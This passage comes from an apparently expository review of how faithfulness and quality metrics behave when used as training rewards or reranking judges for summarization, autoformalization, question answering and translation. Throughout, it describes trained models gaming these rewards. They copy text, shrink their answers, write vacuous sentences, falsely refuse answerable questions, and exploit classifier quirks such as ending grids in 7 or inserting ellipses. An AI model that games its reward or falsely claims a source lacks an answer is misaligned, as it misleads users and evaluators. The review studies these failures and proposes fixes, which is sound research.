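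The judge ranked the four systems in the same order as the raters did, and its estimate of the largest improvement, 31 percentage points, was close to the raters' 29. But it greatly underestimated the remaining failure rate. It classified 5.3% of the weakly regularized model's summaries as unfaithful, compared with 43.4% for the raters.

### A ceiling on the detection rate

The last two columns of the table follow from the other figures and are not in the paper. The judge can't catch more failures than the number of summaries it flags, so its detection rate is at most the share it flags divided by the share the raters fail. For the supervised model, the judge flagged 36.1% of summaries and the raters failed 72.7%, so the judge caught at most half of the failures. For the model trained with weak regularization, the judge flagged 5.3% and the raters failed 43.4%, so the judge caught at most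 about 12%.

Some flags were probably false alarms, so the real detection rates may be lower, but false alarms can't explain the drop. If the judge had kept the detection rate and specificity it had on the supervised summaries, it would have flagged at least 21% of the weakly regularized model's summaries, about four times as many as it did. This holds for any mixture of correct flags and false alarms in the 36.1%.

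Two other sets of summaries show how the judge performs on text it was not used to produce. CLIFF is a summarizer that another team trained to tell reference summaries from deliberately corrupted ones. The judge accepted 68.2% of CLIFF's summaries and the raters accepted 28.3%, which gives a ceiling of 44%. The ceiling for the BBC's own sentences is about 52%, if the judge's acceptance rate on the training set also holds for the sentences that the raters checked. The ceiling is lower than both figures for all three systems built using the judge, including the one where it only filtered the data.

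The last column suggests that the improvement came from failures the judge could catch. If false alarms were rare, these fell from 36 per 100 summaries to 5, while the failures it missed went from 37 to 38. This resembles the earlier invented case, in which the missed kind of failure stayed as common as before. Roit and colleagues write in their limitations section that their models cannot improve on errors that the reward does not detect.

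These figures are rough, but the drop is much larger than their uncertainty. The judge scored the whole test set, while the raters saw only 100 articles, and all three agreed on just 60% of the summaries. The paper treats each system's 300 ratings as independent, which gives margins of error of about five percentage points. If each summary counts only once, the margins grow to nine or ten points, and the ceiling could be anywhere from 44% to 56% for the supervised model and from 10% to 16% for the weakly regularized one.

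A more serious objection is that the raters applied a stricter standard than the entailment model. They were told to answer "no" for any slight deviation, while an entailment model may be designed to allow small ones. If the roughly 37 in every 100 summaries that the raters failed had only trivial errors, the model could still be catching most of the serious ones.

### The errors that survived

By majority vote, the raters found 39 of the weakly regularized model's 100 summaries unsupported. Roit and colleagues examined the phrases the raters had objected to. In 28 of these summaries, the problem was a local addition, mostly a person's name, a number, a place or a role that the article didn't mention. For example, one article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. Five more summaries contradicted the article, and five contained major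 inventions.

The reward had accepted most of the 28. All of them fail the conjunctive rule, however small the added detail, so the strict standard was the right one for measuring faithfulness. Models learn this kind of error from XSum's opening sentences.

O'Malley did hold an ambassador's post, so the summary is similar to the case of the ferry that really had hit a pier. Roit and colleagues suspect that the entailment model relies partly on what it learned in its own training rather than only on the article. If so, a summarizer can add widely known facts without losing reward, which will mislead a reader who wants to know what the article says.

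The team also examined how summaries changed when the judge's verdict did. They saved the strongly regularized model's summaries of 200 articles every 4,000 training steps and studied 60 cases in which the verdict flipped between consecutive checkpoints. Most flips went from rejection to acceptance and happened only once. In 13 cases the model replaced a detail with something broader, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about two astronauts. In 27 it dropped a detail, such as the offense for which police had arrested two people. In 16 it changed the main claim. Many of these edits probably made the summary more faithful, although omission becomes a problem when the reward encourages too much of it.

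### A second metric and a smaller model

Roit and colleagues also scored the summaries with Q², a question-answering metric that had no role in training. It rose from 41.1 for the supervised model to 43.0 with filtered data, 48.4 with strong regularization and 54.8 with weak regularization. The gain of 14 points is less than half the gain on the entailment score. The difference can't be read as the amount by which the entailment score exaggerated the improvement, because a point of Q² needn't correspond to one more faithful summary in a hundred, and the raters' gain was 29 points. The Q² scores do confirm, from outside the training loop, that the improvement was real and that the four systems come in the same order.

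An outside metric matters more when there are no human raters. On summaries of Reddit posts, the entailment model accepted 99.4% of the output of a model trained on its reward and 94.6% of the output of a model that Stiennon and colleagues had trained on human preferences. Roit and colleagues conclude that the general entailment reward beat the specialized reward learned from human preferences. But only the first model had been trained on the entailment reward, and no human compared the two systems. Q², an outside metric, also scored the entailment-trained model higher, by 3.4 points on Reddit posts and 0.7 on news articles, so the direction of the result may well be right. The 99.4% acceptance rate is still weak evidence of how many summaries were faithful, because the detection rate may have fallen on Reddit posts as it did on XSum.

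Model size also affected summary length. Roit and colleagues trained three sizes of T5 with the same settings, and the entailment score rose for all of them. The two larger models, with 770 million and 11 billion parameters, kept their summaries at roughly the same length, but the smallest, with 220 million, shortened its summaries to about half the length of the reference sentences. They call this hacking the reward, since a summary that says very little contains few claims that could be rejected. They suggest that larger models have other ways to raise the score, and that the KL penalty works better when the starting model is strong enough to give poor summaries a low probability.

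Later papers cite the study partly for these problems. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* cites it for the instability of training on a single metric, and *Copying Is Not Grounding* cites it for the risk that an entailment reward trades informativeness for consistency. The smallest model showed that trade-off, but the raters found that the largest model's summaries captured the main idea more often, even though they were shorter.

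### Two metrics that each favor their own student

A second study from 2023, *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning* (Chern, Wang and colleagues), included human ratings and trained three models, each with a different metric. A pretrained summarizer wrote several candidate summaries for each article, and the metric ranked them. The loss function penalizes the model unless it gives a higher-ranked candidate a higher probability per word than a lower-ranked one, by a large enough margin. The first metric was ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a reference summary and is a poor guide to faithfulness. The second was BARTScore, the log-probability that a language model assigns to the summary given the source. The third was DAE, an entailment metric that checks the grammatical links between words and scores a summary by its least supported link. Each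 model's metric also determined when its training stopped.

On XSum, an expert annotator read 200 summaries from each model.

| Trained on | BARTScore (higher is better) | DAE | Judged faithful by the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | −2.42 | 32.8 | 38% |
| BARTScore | −1.87 | 37.5 | 51% |
| DAE | −2.38 | 40.9 | 50% |

The models trained on BARTScore and DAE were about equally faithful, and both were more faithful than the ROUGE model. Yet each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on it. On BARTScore, the DAE model gained only 0.04 over the ROUGE model, while the BARTScore model gained 0.55. A team that used BARTScore for evaluation would have concluded that training on DAE had failed, although the annotator found a gain of 12 points. Half of the summaries from the two better models were still unfaithful.

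On a second news collection, CNN/Daily Mail, the annotator found 99 of 100 summaries faithful for both models, up from 76 for the ROUGE model. The reference summaries in that collection stay close to the wording of the articles, and faithfulness is much easier to reach. One person made all these judgments, so we can't know how often a second reader would have disagreed.

### Rewriting systems

*Right at My Level* (Jeong, Park and Yu, 2026) also trains with an entailment score, using it as one of three rewards for a system that simplifies text for language learners in four languages. An entailment model compares each original sentence with its simplified version and awards 1 if each follows from the other, 0.5 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Checking whether the original follows from the simplified version makes it harder to score well by leaving things out.

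A similar gap between scores and human judgments can appear when the score measures something other than faithfulness. In *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, Mustakova and Sorokin (2026) trained a model to rewrite Russian texts for three levels of learner. They used the same reading-level scorer to choose the preference pairs and to grade the results. It placed 87% of 2,256 simplifications at the intended level. An annotator checked the grammar of 60 of them against the official standards and found that 75% matched. The two measures are not quite the same, because the annotator ignored vocabulary, and with 60 texts the margin of error is about 11 points.

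The most detailed human checks come from autoformalization, the translation of mathematical problems from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean. A compiler checks only whether the translation is valid Lean, so developers use language models to judge whether it states the same problem. This standard is stricter than faithfulness because the formal statement must not add or drop a condition.

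In *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025), Guo, Wang and colleagues built a judge from two language models that accepts a translation only if both rate it consistent with the problem. On a test set of correct statements and subtly altered ones, it flagged 94% of the altered statements but accepted only 60% of the correct ones. The team kept only training examples that had passed the judge, and the finished model, ATF, calls it while working and revises a translation that fails. The same judge scored the final tests. Three experts also checked 100 translations per benchmark, both for ATF and for its strongest rival, another team's Goedel-V2-Formalizer-32B.

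| Benchmark | Rival: judge | Rival: experts | ATF: judge | ATF: experts | ATF's lead: judge | ATF's lead: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath-Lite | 85.4% | 92% | 94.5% | 95% | 9.1 | 3 |
| ProverBench | 79.7% | 81% | 89.8% | 85% | 10.1 | 4 |
| CombiBench | 36.3% | 22% | 65.4% | 49% | 29.1 | 27 |

The experts confirmed that ATF is better, and on CombiBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks, they confirmed nearly all of its lead. On the other two, the lead shrinks from nine or ten points with the judge to three or four with the experts, which on 100 problems could be chance. The judge's low specificity probably explains much of the drop. It rejects many correct translations, which lowers the rival's score. These false rejections hurt ATF less because it keeps revising until the judge accepts the translation.

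Of every 100 ATF translations on CombiBench, the experts found that about 41 compiled but stated the wrong problem, while the judge rejected only 21 that compiled. The judge therefore caught at most about 52% of ATF's compiled mistranslations, compared with at most 69% of the rival's. Training and revision against the judge can't fully explain this, because the upper limit is also lower for strong rivals than for weak ones, and it was 95% for the weakest system the experts checked. Better translators seem to make subtler mistakes. Even so, when ATF had 32 attempts at each CombiBench problem, the judge accepted at least one for every problem, although the experts had passed only 49% of single attempts.

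Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found much closer agreement in *ReForm*. They trained a formalizer by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, and a translation earned the main reward only if it compiled and the judge CriticLean-14B accepted it. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) introduced that judge in *CriticLean*, where they also had an existing formalizer retry until its translation compiled and such a judge accepted it. Human inspectors checked the results for 50 problems and found 84% correct, up from 54% when translations only had to compile. The judge had accepted the other 16% even though they were wrong.

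For the 8-billion-parameter version of ReForm, human annotators and two judges assessed the translations on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Human annotators | CriticLean-14B (main reward) | Qwen3-235B (default evaluator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, 244 problems | 86.1% | 92.2% | 87.7% |
| ProofNet, 186 problems | 69.4% | 69.4% | 65.6% |

Chen and colleagues present CriticLean-14B as an independent check on their results, although its verdicts were the main reward in training. Their default evaluator wasn't independent either, since Qwen3-235B models had helped produce the training examples and supplied a secondary reward. The human check therefore matters most, and it shows little inflation. The exact match on ProofNet is weaker evidence than it looks, because about two thirds of the failures there didn't compile and needed no judge. Of the miniF2F translations that compiled, roughly 30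 were wrong, but CriticLean-14B rejected only about 15.

Reinforcement learning also changed this model less than it changed Roit and colleagues' summarizer. According to the default evaluator, it added 2.5 points on miniF2F and 3.3 on ProofNet over training on examples alone, so the judge's verdicts had less opportunity to diverge from the annotators'. The annotators didn't assess the model before reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether the judge's detection rate fell at all.

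Formalizers that learn from consistency checks still get the meaning wrong. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that compiler feedback has made invalid syntax a smaller problem, and that the harder failures are now statements that differ in meaning from the original, are too strict or are trivially true.

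## What models learn to write when faithfulness is the reward

A faithful output can still be unhelpful, so a model can raise its faithfulness score by writing safer text without getting better at putting a source into its own words.

Suppose a passenger asks when the Norby ferry will stop, for how long, and what pass holders can use instead. The notice contains all three answers, but each of these replies could still earn a high score.

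| Habit | Reply | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the source | "The Norby ferry will stop running on 3 March so that engineers can repair its hull." | Yes |
| Writing less | "It stops on 3 March." | Yes |
| Dropping specifics | "Repairs will interrupt the ferry for a while." | Yes |
| Stating what needs no evidence | "The ferry will stop running." | Yes |
| Refusing | "The notice doesn't say how long the ferry will be out of service." | No |

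A judge is right to accept any of the first four replies. If a system writes only replies like these, its reported failure rate of zero is accurate but too narrow to be informative, because passengers still don't learn about the bus. The refusal is unfaithful because the notice gives six weeks, so if the judge accepts it, the reported failure rate is false.

A second faithfulness judge or a careful reader can show that a faithfulness score is wrong. But if they check only whether the source supports the text, they will miss problems that the score doesn't measure.

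### Why copying raises the score

The most detailed study of these habits is *Copying Is Not Grounding*, which trained models to answer questions from retrieved passages. It counts a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie in verbatim matches of five or more words with the passages, and as authored otherwise. Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, and let s_c and s_a be the shares of copied and authored sentences that the checker supports. The reward is the overall share of supported sentences, so

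R = ρ·s_c + (1 − ρ)·s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

If the checker marks 80% of the sentences a model writes itself and 98% of the sentences it copies as supported, an answer with 39% copied sentences scores 0.87 on average. Raising the copied share to 73% increases the score to 0.93, although the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable.

Real models show the same gap. On ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself and 4.2% of those it copied. In another collection, human labels for 131,087 sentences showed error rates of 12.2% for authored sentences and 1.9% for copied ones, so the checker's higher scores for copied text are mostly justified. Copying is a safe way to be faithful, but it adds little for a reader who could read the passages directly.

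The incentive to copy exists before training begins. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each question from each model before training, the highest-scoring answers contained more copied text than average, for every model and every set of questions.

### What the models learned

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways and tested it on ASQA. In the table, a vacuous sentence is one the checker accepts even when given only the question, such as "The song was released" for a question about a song. Exact match is the share of reference short answers that appear in the model's answer. Copying in the table is measured in words, whereas ρ is measured in sentences.

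| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

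Plain GRPO nearly maximized the reward, but the answers shrank to about a fifth of their original length and lost much of the requested information. By the end, 81% contained no sentence of the model's own.

Copying alone can't account for a reward of 98.9, because at the untrained model's support rates, an answer made entirely of copied sentences would average only 95.8. The rest of the gain probably comes from writing less, since a model that writes one sentence can choose the safest. Deleting the one unsupported sentence from a three-sentence answer raises its reward from 0.67 to 1. The incentive is even stronger under the conjunctive rule. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of being unsupported, 40% of ten-sentence answers fail, compared with 5% of one-sentence answers. Roit and colleagues' smallest summarizer halved its output under a similar reward.

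A checker that had no role in training would not have revealed the problem. MiniCheck-Flan-T5 classified 82.5% of the authored sentences as supported before training and 96.1% of the few that remained afterward. Under plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B instead copied less than before and settled on sentences such as "A film was made." Its reward reached 99.8, and MiniCheck classified 99.8% of its authored sentences as supported. Both the training checker and MiniCheck were probably right about nearly every sentence, but exact match fell from 35.2 to 0.5.

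Part of the problem is that GRPO weights whole answers, so a copied sentence becomes more likely whenever the rest of its answer scores well. In samples from the untrained models, about half of the copied sentences, and two thirds of the authored ones that were supported and not vacuous, were in answers whose probability GRPO would have raised or lowered. Of these, it would have made 72% of the copied sentences and 76% of the authored ones more likely, so the update hardly distinguished between them. It would also have reinforced 59% of the vacuous sentences in such answers.

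DPO also increased copying, but by less. When the researchers used pairs in which the two answers copied almost equally and differed by at most one sentence in length, the trained model still copied 44.9% of its words, up from 38.8%. This is probably because the checker accepts even authored sentences more often when they are closer to the source. It accepted 75% of those least similar to any sentence in the passages and 91% of the most similar.

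### Penalties that move the problem

Both penalties in the table worked in a narrow sense. The KL penalty held copying at its original level, but the model refused more than twice as often and wrote shorter answers with more vacuous sentences. A stronger KL penalty would not have fixed this, because in the ideal solution given earlier, training favors whatever raises the reward at every penalty strength. A stronger penalty only shrinks the shortcut and the reward gain together.

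The copy penalty subtracted a multiple of the share of copied words from the reward. The researchers set the multiple to 0.071 so that copying would earn no more reward than writing. In the model's own samples, this was the gap between the support rates of sentences it copied and sentences it wrote itself. The share of copied words fell to 11.8%. But refusals contain no copied words and the checker usually accepted them, so the model learned to decline nearly two thirds of the questions.

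Many of these refusals were false. An automatic judge found that the passages contain the answer to about 70% of the ASQA questions, so a model that declines 64.5% of all questions must wrongly decline at least 34% of all questions. Because the reward stayed at 92, the checker must have accepted most of these wrong refusals, even though each makes a false claim about the source, like the reply to the ferry passenger. The copy penalty was meant to correct a score that was accurate but narrow, and it made the score inaccurate. Across four models and five sets of questions, 47% of the refusals under the copy penalty concerned questions that the passages answered at least in part, compared with 15% of the untrained models' refusals.

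Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together in text that a reward model scores highly, so a model that is no longer rewarded for one can still earn reward through the others. They trained a small Llama model on a general-purpose reward model and subtracted points for length. Its answers became shorter but more confident. It also answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, although its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. When they trained without the length penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused both effects.

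Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of existing responses can show whether a fix has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. This is because the new bias appears only in what the newly trained model writes. They recommend testing the trained model's outputs and tracking several features at once. They reviewed 30 published fixes, and none came with enough reported evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. For a faithfulness reward, the table above suggests tracking copying, length, vacuous sentences and refusals, along with some measure of whether the answer contains what the question asked for.

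### Detail without relevance

Another approach is to reward usefulness directly, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) did in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to write long factual answers. They scored answers with VeriScore, which splits each answer into claims and checks them against web search results. VeriScore measures factual accuracy rather than faithfulness, because users supply no source, but the incentives are similar. Chen and colleagues report that a model rewarded only for accuracy can learn to write much shorter answers, because it is far easier to get a few facts right than many.

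This happened in the first stage of their training, which used no reinforcement learning. For each question, they sampled ten answers and trained the model to imitate the most accurate one. The share of correct claims rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the average number of correct claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. For DPO, they therefore required the two answers in each pair to have similar lengths. That restored the detail, but GPT-4o rated the resulting answers better than the starting model's in only 37.8% of comparisons.

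They then compared several rewards for reinforcement learning. A detail term grows with the logarithm of the number of correct claims. A relevance term adds a bonus when a language model prefers the answer to a reference model's answer.

| Reward | Accurate claims | Correct claims per answer | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
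| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

In this comparison, the accuracy reward alone didn't shorten the answers, possibly because it divides the number of correct claims by the total number of claims plus one. One correct claim earns 0.5 and fifty earn 0.98, so adding correct claims raises the reward. The answers did become less relevant. Asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version of the model called him an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Adding the detail term improved both factual measures but made the answers worse, because the model added more general statements that were true but irrelevant.

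The relevance bonus solved most of this problem and lowered accuracy by less than two points. But no human checked the claims. Chen and colleagues used different language models inside VeriScore for training and testing, and they acknowledge that the trained model may still have adapted to the method's quirks. The win rates show that some scores were too narrow, but not how much of the 23-point gain in accuracy is real.

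Metrics that count claims can also reward obvious ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times gets a perfect score from any metric that reports the share of verified claims. Models they trained to write obvious or repetitive text scored above 80% while conveying almost nothing.

Their remedy is a filter that runs before verification. It drops any claim that follows from another claim in the same text. It also weights each remaining claim by how surprising it is, using

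weight = −log P(claim | facts true of anyone in the domain),

where for biographies those facts might be that the subject exists and is a person. A claim that follows from them gets a weight near zero, so a model gains little by adding it.

### Rewarding only what the model writes

The method that *Copying Is Not Grounding* proposes, Authored-Sentence Credit, applies a similar idea to training. A sentence earns credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, the question alone doesn't support it, and the passages do. If the checker gives a qualifying sentence a probability p above 0.5 of being supported, its credit is

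1 − ln p / ln 0.5,

which is 0.58 for p = 0.75 and 0.99 for p = 0.99. All other sentences earn zero.

The second change is to pool the sentences of all eight answers to a question and compute each sentence's weight from its credit, the way GRPO computes an answer's weight from its reward. If half of the sentences earn full credit and half earn none, the first half get a weight of +1 and the rest get −1, whichever answers they belong to. A copied or vacuous sentence always gets the lowest weight in its group, even if the rest of its answer is good.

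To test the method, the researchers used two automatic evaluators that had no role in training. The language model Gemma-4-31B judged what share of the authored sentences was unsupported, and MiniCheck-Flan-T5 counted the supported ones. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over five sets of questions. The sentence reward scores each sentence separately but doesn't test for copying or vacuity.

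| Training | Unsupported share of authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 23.3% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 11.8% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 2.9% | 3.0 | 0.2% |

The model that refuses four questions in five has by far the lowest error rate, even under a judge that was not used in its training. Only the count of supported sentences reveals the problem. Authored-Sentence Credit lowered the error rate and raised that count for all four models on all five sets of questions. The median changes were a 38% drop in the error rate and a 46% rise in the count.

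On the original reward, averaged over all models and question sets, GRPO with a KL penalty scored 92.7 and Authored-Sentence Credit scored 90.6. A team that used this reward to choose between them would have picked GRPO, even though the models it trains refuse more and write fewer supported sentences.

Human annotators confirmed the improvement. For 250 questions from ELI5, a set of questions that ask for explanations, they checked one randomly chosen authored sentence from Llama-3.1-8B before training and one after. They found 33.2% of the sentences unsupported before and 24.8% after, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). Gemma's rates for the same model and question set were 27.9% and 17.4%, which are lower both times and show a larger relative improvement. The two measurements used different samples of sentences, so part of the disagreement may be chance. The human check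 covers only authored sentences from one model on one set of questions.

In a separate comparison of whole answers, the annotators preferred the new model's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, with the rest tied.

The new reward is also flawed, because it gives no credit for declining to answer. The trained models answered most of the questions that the untrained models had rightly refused, and on those questions Gemma usually chose the refusal as better. The copying test compares only exact words, so a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. The trained models didn't exploit this much, and they wrote fewer near-copies than the untrained models in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

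### When the high score is false

The habits described so far mostly produce faithful text, but some can also hide unfaithful text from a judge that relies on surface features.

*Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared two entailment metrics, FactCC and DAE, with human ratings of 16 news summarizers. Chern and colleagues used DAE to train one of the summarizers in their study. Durmus and colleagues also measured density, roughly the average length of the stretches that a summary copies from its article. DAE's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with density but only 0.38 with the human ratings. For FactCC, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.36. Some dialogue metrics also correlated with reply length. One had a correlation of 0.51 with length and 0.50 with human ratings.

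This reliance on copying does little visible harm on ordinary test data. Density alone identified the more faithful of two summarizers 81% of the time, about as often as DAE. But among summarizers that copied little and were still highly faithful, DAE was right only 38% of the time, which is below chance. Durmus and colleagues reduced the problem by training a new metric to judge faithfulness while penalizing it if density could be predicted from its internal representation. The new metric was right 85% of the time overall and 59% of the time among the highly faithful summarizers that copied little.

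Copying sentences from the source can even offset an invented sentence in a summary's score. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, took summaries with known errors and either corrected the error or left it in place and added random sentences from the source. For most of the six metrics they tested, the added sentences raised the score about as much as the correction did, or more. Averaging sentence scores would produce this effect even if each sentence were judged perfectly. If one of two sentences is invented, the score is 0.5, and adding two copied sentences raises it to 0.75 without removing the invention.

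Ramprasad and Wallace could also raise many scores by appending stock phrases with no content. For the entailment metric and the specialized checkers, the increase was often larger than the gap between a less faithful summarizer and a more faithful one. GPT-4o-mini, a prompted language model, was the most robust to these edits, but its prior knowledge could distort its scores. When the researchers altered a source to contradict well-known facts, the model scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

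A metric's weaknesses matter more once a model is trained to maximize it. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) identifies three ways a learned reward can score bad text highly, and tests each with reinforcement learning. Some of the experiments use Sudoku grids, because a program can check exactly whether a completed grid is valid.

The first source is mislabeled training data. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on a million grids, including 500 invalid ones that were labeled valid and all ended in 7. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on ordinary test data. A model trained on its scores learned to end about 85% of its grids in 7. Its average reward rose to about 0.85, but fewer than 15% of its grids were valid, so the classifier was rejecting at most about a fifth of the invalid ones. A generator trained to imitate the examples labeled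 valid, including the mislabeled ones, produced valid grids 75% of the time.

Correct labels can also produce a misleading reward if a harmless feature accompanies good text. In one set of translations, experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses as free of errors. A translation model trained on a reward learned from these labels put ellipses into more than three quarters of its translations. The translations' overlap with reference translations fell, despite a KL penalty.

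The remaining source is text unlike anything in the reward's training data. One Sudoku classifier was trained only on grids that ended in 1. It wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1 and 659 in 1,000 that ended in other digits. After a generator was trained on the classifier's scores, fewer than 10% of its grids were valid, although its average reward exceeded 0.8.

The same gap in coverage produced a narrow score in a real summarization task. The reward came from a faithfulness classifier trained on summaries of at least seven tokens (words or parts of words). More than 90% of the summaries from the model trained on this reward had two tokens or fewer. Pang and colleagues concede that the articles may technically entail such summaries, so the classifier wasn't clearly wrong.

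These habits are hard to predict from the reward. When Pang and colleagues repeated the translation experiment, the favored token was sometimes "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the tokens in the annotated data. One translation had parents "conduct the campaign day" where the reference described them complaining on Facebook. The researchers suspect that if developers suppressed such words one by one, the model would learn to exploit other features, possibly ones harder for people to notice.

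## Reranking, filtering and decoding with a metric

The filter and best-of-16 calculations showed that a judge can distort its own evaluation without any training. Researchers have tested this on real systems, and have also studied metrics used to choose a model's training examples. The best measurements come from machine translation, where an annual contest pays people to assess the outputs. Translation metrics are broader than faithfulness judges because they score overall quality, including fluency, but developers use them in the same ways.

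### An early test with summaries

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) reranked news summaries with entailment models and had people check the result. For each sentence in a candidate summary, they took the highest entailment probability across the article's sentences. They averaged these probabilities to score the candidate, then selected the candidate with the highest score.

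They first compared five entailment models on 107 articles. For each article, crowd workers had found at least one correct and one incorrect summary among five candidates. The summarizer's own first choice was incorrect for 42.1% of the articles. Reranking with BERT, the strongest of the five, lowered this to 28.0%, and ESIM, an older model, lowered it to 39.3%. Two of the other models raised the error rate.

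BERT wasn't available for the final test, so Falke and colleagues used ESIM to rerank 100 candidate summaries for each of 100 new articles. The share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Reranking replaced 11 incorrect summaries with correct ones and 14 correct summaries with incorrect ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This lack of improvement could not have been detected from ESIM's scores, because the summaries had been selected for scoring well on ESIM.

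In one of their examples, an article reported that a house built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, had opened for inspection a day after his death. One candidate sentence wrongly said that the house "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave this sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%, and four scored it above a correct alternative. These models are long out of date, but the experiment had the essential features of later cases.

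### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Translation developers often use a more elaborate form of reranking, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Many translation metrics compare a translation with a human reference, and a new text has no reference yet. MBR decoding uses the model's own candidates in its place:

1. Sample n candidate translations from the model.
2. Score each candidate with the metric, treating every other candidate in turn as the reference, and average the scores.
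3. Return the candidate with the highest average.

For a source x and a set of candidates C, the system returns the h in C that maximizes

(1/(n − 1)) Σ M(x, h, r),

where M is the metric and the sum runs over all the other candidates r. With 20 candidates, this takes 380 comparisons.

Suppose a model translates a foreign version of the ferry notice and produces three candidates: (A) "The ferry stops on 3 March", (B) "The ferry will stop on 3 March" and (C) "The ferry stops on 3 May". If the metric gives A and B a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.8, and B and C 0.7, the averages are 0.85 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.75 for C, so the system returns A. The "risk" in the name is the expected loss from choosing a candidate when the right translation is uncertain, and the samples represent that uncertainty.

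The method favors whatever most of the samples have in common, as measured by the metric, so it removes many random mistakes. But if May had appeared in most of the candidates, the method would probably have returned the wrong date. It also selects for the metric's errors, as in the winner's curse calculation.

### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the general problem metric interference. Several of them work at Unbabel, the company behind the COMET metric and the Tower translation models, both of which they used in their experiments. In an ordinary evaluation, the score is M(x, h(x), r), where h(x) is the system's translation and r is a human reference. Under interference, the translation itself depends on M or on a related metric M′, so the score becomes

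M(x, h(x; M′), r).

Interference is direct when the system uses the metric to choose among outputs at inference time, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when the metric affects outputs through the model's weights, as in data filtering and preference training. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more.

To study indirect interference, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, on 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. They trained one version on a random sample and the others on the examples that scored highest on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. All three metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and the versions used for filtering need no reference translation. Any two of the metrics' selections shared at most about 3% of their combined examples. The table shows the results for English to Chinese.

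| Training examples chosen by | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| xCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Every filter beat random sampling on all three metrics, so filtering probably helped. But on each metric, the best score went to the model trained on the examples that metric had selected, so which filter looks best depends on the metric used for evaluation. Chern and colleagues found the same pattern with summarizers.

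The pattern largely disappeared in the other three translation directions. There, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection had the best score in 26 of 27 comparisons, including nearly all of those that used xCOMET or MetricX. From German to English, the models trained on data selected with xCOMET and MetricX each scored worse than the random baseline on the metric used to select their data. Filtering with a metric therefore doesn't always raise that metric's score. People didn't rate these translations, so the size of any inflation is unknown.

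### Decoding with 20 candidates

To test for direct interference, Pombal and colleagues sampled 20 translations per source from Tower-v2-7B and applied MBR decoding with four metrics. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained on human ratings. ChrF counts the character sequences a translation shares with the reference, and BLEU counts the shared word sequences. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. These are the scores for English to Chinese.

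| Decoding | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
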